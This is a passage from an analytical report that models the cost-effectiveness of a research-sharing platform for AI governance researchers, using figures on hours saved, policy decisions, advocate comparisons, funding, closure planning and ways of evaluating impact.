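If *U* users each save *h* hours a month, the platform saves 12 × *U* × *h* hours a year. With the numbers above, that is 2,880 hours, or about 1.6 full-time researchers each working 1,800 hours a year. The hours saved are net of time spent on the platform, so someone who spends an hour a month browsing and posting has to save three hours of other work to gain two.

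At $125,000 a year, each hour saved costs about $43. Whether that is cheap depends on what researchers' time is worth. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published some fictional but representative grants to show donors what their money might fund. One paid a cybersecurity graduate $50 an hour, and another paid a machine learning researcher $120,000 for a year, or about $67 an hour. If an hour of a researcher's time is worth about $60, the platform breaks even when the average user saves 1.45 hours a month.

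| Users | Hours saved per user per month | Hours saved a year | Cost of each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 960 | $130 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 720 | $174 |
| 120 | 1 | 1,440 | $87 |
| 120 | 2 | 2,880 | $43 |
| 120 | 4 | 5,760 | $22 |
| 300 | 2 | 7,200 | $17 |

Saving an hour and a half a month is a modest requirement, since one relevant memo a year could save a researcher the full 17 hours or so. But an average saving of two hours could also come from 20 people who save ten hours each and 100 who save 24 minutes each. Most of the platform's value would then depend on whether those 20 stayed.

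### Calendar time

Saving hours on part of a project shortens the whole project by less than one might expect. If the platform makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, a 12-month project takes

12 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) months.

With *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 1.2, the project takes 11.4 months, a gain of 0.6 months or about 18 days. Even a platform that made its 30% of the work instantaneous would only cut the project to 8.4 months, because the other 70% (interviews, drafting and waiting for co-authors) would take as long as before.

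These 18 days don't fit very well with the two hours a month. A full-time researcher who saves two hours a month saves 24 hours out of 1,800, or 1.3% of the year, which is about five days. Saving 18 days, or 5% of the year, would take 7.5 hours a month. Both figures can be right only if the platform mostly shortens waiting, for example by finding a reviewer in a day instead of a fortnight. Otherwise, the 18-day figure is almost four times too high.

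### Decisions

Suppose that projects finish evenly through the year and that an official considers proposals once a year. Finishing 0.6 months earlier then moves 0.6/12, or 5%, of projects into an earlier review, which is two out of 40. If decision-makers use 10% of those projects and half of the resulting changes last, the platform adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 timely decisions a year, or one every ten years.

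If the platform instead saves no time but raises the chance of use from 10% to 12%, it adds 40 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.4 decisions a year, four times as many as when it saves time.

Quality adds more than speed here because it raises the chance of use by a fifth, while speed moves only a twentieth of the projects to an earlier window. Let *N* be the number of projects, *m* the share that speed moves to an earlier window, *u* the chance of use, Δ*u* the increase in that chance, and *L* the share of changes that last. Speed adds *N* × *m* × *u* × *L* and quality adds *N* × Δ*u* × *L*. *N* and *L* cancel, so quality adds more whenever Δ*u*/*u* is greater than *m*. Better work can help any of the 40 projects, but finishing 18 days sooner helps only the 2 that reach an earlier window.

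If the official returns to the same subject every year, a project that misses one window can use the next. The 0.1 decisions gained from speed would then have happened anyway, a year later, and would be additional only if a missed window never reopened. The 0.4 decisions would not otherwise have happened.

The two-point rise is a guess, and the best evidence for its size comes from a different kind of infrastructure. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme whose staff ask congressional offices what evidence they need and then find researchers who can supply it. In a randomised trial, offices in the programme were over 20% more likely than other offices to introduce bills on children and families that included research evidence. A rise from 10% to 12% is also a 20% relative increase. But the offices only used more evidence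 in their bills and didn't introduce more of them, and the programme employs people to arrange meetings with researchers. The rise from a platform that researchers use among themselves should therefore be smaller.

The programme's pilot also took about 30 researchers a total of roughly 288 hours to answer requests from ten offices. The same service would use a tenth of the 2,880 hours the platform is supposed to save. That would be worthwhile if the service produced close to a 20% rise.

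### What would make speed matter more

| Change from the starting inputs | Decisions from speed | Decisions from quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The platform saves five days per project, not 18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Windows open every three years | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Windows open every three months | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The chance of use rises only to 10.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half as many projects | 0.05 | 0.20 |
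| One final deadline, with all projects finishing within six weeks of it on either side | 0.40 | 0.20 |

More frequent windows help less than the table suggests, because each project that reaches an earlier window gains less time. With a window every three months, 20% of projects reach an earlier one and gain three months each. With a window every three years, 1.7% do and gain three years each. The average gain across all projects is 0.6 months in both cases.

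The last row is the exception because its projects, like the 100 papers in the first example, cluster around one deadline. Saving 18 days lets a fifth of them meet it when they would otherwise have been late, while better quality helps only the half that would have been on time anyway. A platform for people answering particular consultations should therefore be designed to save days, and one for people doing general research to make their work more usable.

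Otherwise, the platform would have to speed up projects by an implausible amount for the time saved to matter as much. With one window a year, it would have to save 2.4 months on each project to move 20% of them to an earlier window. If it still affected only 30% of the work, it would have to make that part three times as fast.

### Start-up time and the years left

These figures all describe a platform in full use. As in the earlier timetable, a new platform started in December 2026 might take a year to build and another to fill, and its staff would need paying throughout. The next table counts only the gain from quality and assumes that a proposal takes a year to become law, about as long as California's SB 53 took.

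| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Useful years | Total cost | Cost of each hour saved | Extra decisions in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | $125,000 | No hours saved | 0 |
| 2030 | 2 | $500,000 | $87 | 0.4 |
| 2034 | 6 | $1 million | $58 | 2.0 |
| 2050 | 22 | $3 million | $47 | 8.4 |

If we count only the hours saved and value each at $60, a new platform needs a little over five useful years to pay for itself, so it breaks even only if transformative AI doesn't arrive before 2034. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2030 would need each user to save about three hours a month instead of two. Reviving an archive that already has members and drafts avoids most of this problem, because each hour saved costs $43 from the start.

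### Double counting and shared errors

The 2,880 hours, the 18 days and the 0.1 decisions are mostly one gain measured at three points along the chain, so a proposal that lists them as separate benefits counts the same time repeatedly. Decisions can also be counted more than once. If a platform, a think tank and an advocate each claim credit for the same new rule, their funders will believe they paid for three new rules when there was only one.

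Shared errors can do more damage. The calculation so far has treated every lasting change as good, but suppose that a fifth are mistakes, each doing as much harm as a good change does good. Without the platform there are two lasting changes a year, worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 good ones. With the platform there are 2.4, worth 1.44. If members copy a persuasive but flawed memo and the share of mistakes rises from 20% to 25%, the total falls back to 2.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.2, which cancels the platform's whole benefit. If members' criticism instead cuts the share of mistakes to 15%, the total rises to 1.68. That doubles the platform's gain, so good reviewing may add as much as everything else the platform does.

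### The same money spent on an advocate

For $125,000, a funder could also employ about one advocate, or a bit less than one in Washington, where CAIP's ten-person team needed about $160,000 per person.

One way to estimate the advocate's effect is to take an average. At Green-Lowe's ratio of 3.6 researchers to an advocate, 120 researchers have about 33 advocates. If those 33 are responsible for the two lasting changes a year, each accounts for an average of 0.06 a year. Alternatively, an advocate might take four of the 40 proposals and double their chance of use to 20%, which would add 0.2. To match the platform's 0.4, the advocate would have to raise the chance for all four to 30%.

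| Use of $125,000 in one year | Extra lasting decisions |
|---|---|
| Buy researchers' time at $60 an hour | 0.02 |
| Platform that saves 2,880 hours for more research | 0.03 |
| Advocate who achieves the average | 0.06 |
| Platform that saves 18 days on every project | 0.10 |
| Advocate who doubles the chance of four proposals | 0.20 |
| Platform that raises every project's chance from 10% to 12% | 0.40 |

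The platform's position at the bottom of the table depends on a small improvement to all 40 projects. If it improves only ten of them, it adds 0.1 decisions. The advocate can also start sooner. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2030 and passing a law takes a year, a new platform has one productive year and adds 0.4 decisions, while the more effective advocate has three and adds 0.6. And if the existing advocates have no time to promote better proposals, the platform's 0.4 falls towards zero until somebody hires another advocate.

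Advocates' recorded output is easier to count than a platform's, but it consists mostly of steps that come before decisions, such as meetings and statements of support. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), about three full-time advisers won the support of 125 British parliamentarians for ControlAI's campaign in 16 months, or roughly 31 per adviser per year. Dividing by all of ControlAI's nine to 15 staff gives between six and ten, but that is too low because many of them were doing other work. In Canada, one person met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings followed. The assessment declares a conflict of interest: its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they gave ControlAI a chance to comment on the draft. ControlAI (2026) itself reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on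 to support the campaign.

By May 2026 that support had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that the Commons had yet to consider, but no law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which did lead to a law, Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, had between 10 and 20 people working on Parliament for three and a half years, by lgonza's count. That is 35 to 70 person-years for one law, or at most 0.03 laws a year for each advocate, and this campaign was chosen because it succeeded. So 0.2 or 0.4 decisions a year can be realistic only if most of them are small, such as a new question on a reporting form. A funder who wants a major law would need to divide every figure in the table by ten or more.

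ControlAI's leaders have also estimated what much larger budgets would achieve. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put their chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. The first figure would imply a 0.025% chance for $125,000 a year if the chance grew in proportion to the money, but nothing suggests that it does. A critic in the discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* also noted that, according to a footnote, the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". The chance of use in the platform estimate is no better founded, but it is easier to check, because a platform's builder could start within a year or two by asking what happened to the first 40 projects.

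### How funders use estimates like this

Some funders make such calculations. *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes them as rough models that staff use to compare a grant's expected benefits with its cost.

The LTFF relied less on explicit calculations. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had been between 2.0 and 2.5, but was 2.9 when the fund explained the system in 2023. The scores mainly expressed how likely a grant was to deserve funding. They weren't meant to track explicit cost-effectiveness, and managers scored less carefully when a grant was clearly above or below the threshold. One manager guessed that colleagues made an explicit calculation for 5% to 20% of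 grants. Another had made calculations for whole classes of grant, including websites, and then applied rules of thumb to individual cases.

It seems sensible to use the present estimate that way too. A funder can use it to see that a proposal promising only to save time, for 40 users at $125,000 a year, should score badly however good its software is. The estimate can't establish that a platform is worth 0.4 decisions a year.

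The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has published a much more detailed model of field-building. The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on making AI models resistant to deceptive inputs. It gives more weight to more capable researchers and more relevant topics, adds up each participant's work over a career, and subtracts what they would have done without the programme.

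| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event looks 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist, which CAIS attributes mainly to its cost of only about $15 a participant. CAIS assumes that each participant's later research shifts very slightly towards safety, that some of the shift lasts for years, and that a professor counts as ten scientists. Adjusting for people who leave the field, changes in productivity over a career and the lower value of later research cuts the results about fourteenfold. CAIS presents the figures as a starting point for discussion and warns that social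 events don't scale well, so spending $5 million on them would not produce 150,000 years of research.

The same reasoning would greatly change the estimate for a platform. If 120 users moved 2% of their time to questions ten times as useful, the gain would be 120 × 0.02 × 9, or about 22 researcher-years a year, more than 13 times the 1.6 from saved hours. If they moved the same 2% to questions a tenth as useful, they would lose 2.2 researcher-years a year, more than the platform had saved them. Nobody can reliably observe a 2% shift in 120 people, so anyone who includes one in a model can justify almost any platform.

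CAIS's discount for time is more useful. In its model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, mainly because early work in a growing field has more influence on its direction. At that rate, an hour saved two years from now is worth 64% as much as one saved today, which raises the cost of an hour from $43 to $68 before adding the cost of the start-up years. Someone who thinks research gets more valuable as AI models improve would adjust in the other direction.

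The model can't be used to choose between a platform and an advocate. As CAIS points out, the model gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so an advocate who got a law passed would score zero.

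## Building a platform and finding out whether it works

Most of the numbers in the estimate were guesses because the builders of earlier platforms hadn't collected them. A new builder can collect them, but has to decide what to count before anyone logs in. Etulain and colleagues, who evaluated the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, advise funders to start with a stated mission, a clear membership and an agreed theory of change. They also recommend a small set of measures that somebody reviews every three or six months. This fits on one page, so a platform with one employee can manage it as easily as a $26 million fund.

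### Choosing one task

Writing a mission requires choosing a task. Wallsten cites research finding that the most durable institutions start with a narrow but valuable function and last because other people build routines around what they produce. Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, are a recent example. In *Suspension of Submissions to Generalist Preprint Server for Review and Next Steps* (2025), the Center for Open Science announced that its general server would stop taking new papers, while 14 servers run by particular research communities on the same service stayed open.

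An archive of private drafts is less likely to be made redundant by AI models than an index of public papers is, but it starts out empty. Another option is a list of policy proposals, like the one Olvera built with the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It gathered ideas for reducing catastrophic risk from AI that had been scattered across many sources, including private Google Docs. Such a list could help someone find a proposal to draft, but only while somebody keeps it up to date.

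A better first task for the platform may be getting drafts reviewed. A member posts a draft of a consultation response, and two people who know the subject comment within a week. This helps the first user even if the archive is empty, and the drafts and comments gradually fill it. It also aims to improve quality, which added more than speed in most versions of the estimate.

The builder can test this with a mailing list and a spreadsheet. The preprint server arXiv began in much the same way. According to Physics Today (2026), the string theorist Joanne Cohn was emailing unpublished manuscripts to colleagues in 1989, two years before Paul Ginsparg automated the list. If 40 governance researchers won't exchange drafts by email for three months, they probably won't do so with better software either.

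### Who can join

A builder can have both outside criticism and candour by making finished work public and letting authors decide who sees a draft.

Vetting people before they can read drafts would take only five hours a month if ten applied and each application took half an hour, but TAIGA had nobody to do it. Letting any two members vouch for a newcomer would be faster, but it would mostly admit people like the existing members. It is safer to publish the criteria, promise an answer within two weeks and set aside places for advocates and practising lawyers. Officials may need a separate area with only finished memos, because in some countries they might have to disclose drafts they receive.

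### Who contributes and who checks

Large public sites can survive with a tiny share of active contributors. Thompson and Hanley's *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017) reports that Wikipedia had about 30 million registered editors, of whom roughly 120,000, or 0.4%, were active. At that rate, a platform with 120 members would have less than one active contributor on average.

Appeals for help may not raise that share. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2024) asked experts to comment on Wikipedia articles. Of those who got a plain request, 45% said they were willing, compared with 51% of those told that the article matched their expertise. But neither this message nor those about recognition and social impact had a significant effect on what the experts contributed. They wrote longer and better comments when the article was closer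 to their own work. So an editor should send a draft on liability to the three members who have written about it, instead of emailing all 120. A funder should give little weight to a survey in which researchers promise to post.

A platform also needs people to screen out poor submissions, and AI models have made that harder. arXiv's computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere. arXiv's explanation, quoted by 404 Media, was that AI had made papers without new research results fast and easy to write. SocArXiv, a social science server, depends on volunteer moderators. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to reduce the moderators' workload. SocArXiv still accepted 3,162 papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before, and Cohen says the rejection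 rate also rose sharply. Its *AI Policy* (2026) continues a move away from accepting almost everything.

AI policy memos have a lot in common with position papers, so some governance researchers may now want somewhere else to post. A new platform should expect submissions from them and from people whose papers those servers were right to refuse.

Old memos need checking as well. If an archive holds 400 and somebody spends half an hour on each twice a year, that takes 400 hours a year, or more than a fifth of a full-time job. It takes less time if each author sets an expiry date, after which the memo drops out of the search results unless the author or another member renews it.

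### Host and funding

A host can fail even when it has funding. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had philanthropic money, but by Wallsten's account the faculty it belonged to froze its fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew contracts in 2023, a year before it closed. Few researchers would post a candid memo about an AI company on a site that the company paid for, and Wallsten warns that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus because they depend on the goodwill of the companies they study.

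Research data repositories close for organisational reasons at least as often as for lack of money. *Disappearing repositories* (Strecker, Pampel and colleagues, 2023) reports 191 closed repositories in a registry of 3,069. Those with known dates had lasted a median of 12 years. Only 71 had a recorded reason for closing. Of these, 37 closed because the host was reorganising or considered the repository's mission fulfilled, and 27 because they lost their funding.

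It makes more sense for a platform with a budget of $125,000 to start inside a research centre, with a written agreement that it can leave with its name, data and membership list. An independent platform of that size would spend too much of its budget on its own accounts and legal work. It could become independent later, as arXiv did in July 2026 after 25 years at Cornell University. Physics Today reports that arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year and ran a deficit of $297,000, which Cornell could no longer cover. Some donors, especially in Europe and Asia, were reluctant to send money to an American university.

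An endowment like the one Wallsten proposes would be too expensive for a small platform. Wallsten's $250 million would provide about $12 million a year. At that rate, a platform costing $125,000 a year would need $2.6 million, or 21 years' running costs, and the platform may be obsolete in five years. Having several funders is more practical, and two are enough if either could keep a basic service running alone. Wallsten's rules that donors get no board seats, no veto and no right to take the money back also suit a small platform, because they cost nothing.

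The first funding commitment should cover at least three years, so that the platform gets one year of ordinary use after the two start-up years. A one-year grant would run out just as the platform opened.

POSI (2025), a set of principles adopted by operators of scholarly infrastructure, recommends using temporary funding only for temporary activities. A platform that depends on grants can follow this only if it is temporary. Its builder could therefore announce a closing date at the start and extend it only if a review finds good reason to.

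### When to close, and what happens to the drafts

Wallsten proposes that if an institution's research hasn't demonstrably informed any decision after five years, its founders should revise or abandon the design. This test is reasonable for a research institute but too easy for a shared platform. In the estimate, decision-makers would use four of the members' projects a year even without the platform, so after five years it could be credited with 20 successes without having contributed anything. A fairer test would require at least one decision in which something found on the platform had changed the advice.

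Even a good platform might fail that test at first. Raising the chance of use from 10% to 12% produces 0.8 extra uses a year. If these happen at random, the chance of seeing none after *t* years of full use is *e*^(−0.8*t*). That is 45% after one year of full use, when the initial three years of funding end, and 9% after three years of full use, in the project's fifth year. Five years is therefore about right for judging effects on decisions. At the three-year review, a lack of affected decisions is only weak evidence that the platform isn't working, so the builder has to rely on whether members' work has changed.

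Wallsten wants the reviewers to have no stake in the institution's survival or in winning the next evaluation contract. A small platform can afford such reviewers if the review is short. Paying two outsiders for a week each at $60 an hour would cost $4,800, or about 4% of a year's budget.

POSI also calls for a "living will", a plan for how an organisation would hand over its data and services or shut them down, and for reserves to pay for it. An earlier version recommended 12 months' reserves in most cases, but a later version dropped the figure because the right amount varies so much. For a small archive, three months' costs, about $31,000, might be enough to contact every author and carry out their instructions.

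A platform needs such a plan even if its operators intend to preserve the data. Of the 191 repositories that Strecker and colleagues studied, 90 neither kept any access to their data nor named a successor. One had promised to preserve its data in perpetuity and earned a certificate for its practices, then closed five years later with no known successor. Transferring the data to another repository doesn't guarantee that it stays available either, since in three cases the new repository also closed.

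Public data is easier to protect. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA directs users to a copy on Zenodo, a separate research archive. For private drafts, the upload form should let each author choose whether the platform may transfer the draft or must delete it if the platform closes. TAIGA's planned deletion would have applied to every draft.

### Early signs of failure

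Some problems show up long before the three-year review.

| Sign | When to check | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many readers but few contributors | After three months | Posting takes more effort than it seems worth | Ask particular members for particular drafts, and find out why they refuse |
| Access requests more than a month old | Every month | Nobody has paid time to vet people | Pay for the hours or simplify the criteria |
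| One unpaid maintainer | Immediately | The site depends on one person's patience | Pay and train a second person, or set a closing date |
| No example of work that changed because of the platform | After six months of use | Members already get the same help elsewhere | Change the task or close |

TAIGA had both the backlog and the unpaid maintainer by the time Corfield appealed for donations.

Finding examples requires interviews, because usage figures don't contain them and people ignore surveys. In the evaluation by Etulain and colleagues, only eight of 37 grantees answered the survey, but 30 of the 37 people or organisations asked for an interview agreed. A builder could call 15 members chosen at random each quarter and ask what they had opened recently, what they then wrote differently and where else they might have found it. If one member in ten had a good example, the chance of finding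 none in 30 calls would be less than 5%, so two quarters without an example would be a serious warning.

### Giving people access at random dates

A trial can show how members would have done without the platform, which interviews can't. Suppose 120 people apply before the platform opens, and the builder draws lots to admit 60 in January and the other 60 in July. A small team couldn't vet them all at once anyway. If the two groups differ by the end of June by more than luck would explain, the difference is probably due to the platform, because chance decided who got in first.

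With so few people, though, luck can produce quite a large difference. If the outcome has standard deviation σ and each group has *n* members, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A study that uses the usual 5% significance test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs that effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. The smallest effect it can reliably detect is therefore

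2.8 × √(2/60) ≈ 0.51 standard deviations.

If projects take 12 months on average with a standard deviation of four months, the platform would have to save about two months per project for the trial to detect the effect reliably. The estimate assumed a saving of 18 days. A trial this size would miss an effect that small about seven times out of eight, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 1,400 researchers, almost three times as many as work in the non-technical field. A "no significant difference" result would therefore be very weak evidence that the platform had failed.

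Sharing between the groups also shrinks the measured effect. If 70% of the January group use the platform and 20% of the July group get the same material from friends, the measured difference is half the true effect on a user. Assigning whole organisations to a group by lot would reduce this sharing, but colleagues tend to resemble each other, so 60 people from 12 organisations provide less information than 60 unrelated people. The January group would also be using a platform with half its members missing, which probably makes it less useful.

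The builder can improve the odds of detecting an effect by measuring something closer to what the platform does. Everyone in the trial could get the same task in June, such as finding the main objections to compulsory compliance reviews, and reviewers could assess the answers without knowing which group wrote them. If the task takes ten hours on average, with a standard deviation of four, the trial could detect a saving of two hours. That result would show that the platform helps with such tasks, but not that it improves anyone's papers.

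Researchers can also randomise documents instead of people. Thompson and Hanley paid experts to write new Wikipedia articles on scientific topics and posted a random half. Later journal articles echoed the wording of the posted articles more than that of the unposted ones. Counting citations would have missed this, because only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly.

A platform could post every memo but feature a random half in its newsletter, then ask members which ones they had used. This trial would need many memos. With 40, it could detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, while with 400 it could detect effects of 0.28. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes an earlier trial that assigned 3,245 papers to open or subscription access to study the effect on citations. A small archive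 also has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, where an average new chemistry article is read tens of thousands of times within months, according to Thompson and Hanley.

### Tracing a decision back to its sources

A trial with 120 people won't show whether a platform affects regulation, because regulatory decisions are too rare. The alternative is to study each decision individually. For example, a regulator might start requiring third-party compliance reviews every two years, and the platform's builder might think the idea came from a member's memo.

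An investigator should start from the rule and work backwards. Comparing its drafts shows when the two-year interval first appeared. Submissions that arrived just before then may contain the same interval and reasons for it. Without mentioning the platform, the investigator asks the officials which submissions influenced them, then asks whoever wrote the matching submission where the idea came from. The platform's records can then show whether that person opened the memo before writing the submission.

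The memo has to be older than the draft rule, but this is weak evidence because many other documents are older too. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence. If the memo gives the wrong cost for a review and the same figure appears in both the submission and the regulator's explanation, coincidence is unlikely.

Influence on courts is the easiest to trace because judges explain their decisions in writing. Etulain and colleagues describe how a New Jersey court cited the work of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in the Pickett case. A federal court in Pennsylvania later cited Pickett and agreed with the foundation's arguments. A citation in a government report is weaker evidence because officials can cite research to support a decision they had already made. Influence on companies often leaves no public record.

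Even a clear trail from the memo to the rule doesn't prove that the platform mattered. The investigator should ask the memo's author who would have received it by email if the platform hadn't existed. If the submission's author is on that list, the memo deserves credit but the platform probably doesn't. It would also count against the platform if the interval was already in the regulator's first draft, if the submission's author never opened the memo, or if a widely read public paper had made the same proposal. A similar regulator abroad adopting the same interval without hearing from any member would be weaker evidence against the platform.

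At the start of each year, the builder should list ten decisions that members hope to influence. To avoid studying only successes, an outsider should later check whether members' work affected each of the ten and, where it didn't, find out why. Wallsten points out that research can go unused because it was wrong, because the problem didn't call for it, or because nobody got it to policymakers in a form they could use. If the platform's memos are wrong, it needs better reviewers. If regulators don't need the memos, it should choose a different task. If good memos never reach regulators, the next grant should probably pay for an advocate.
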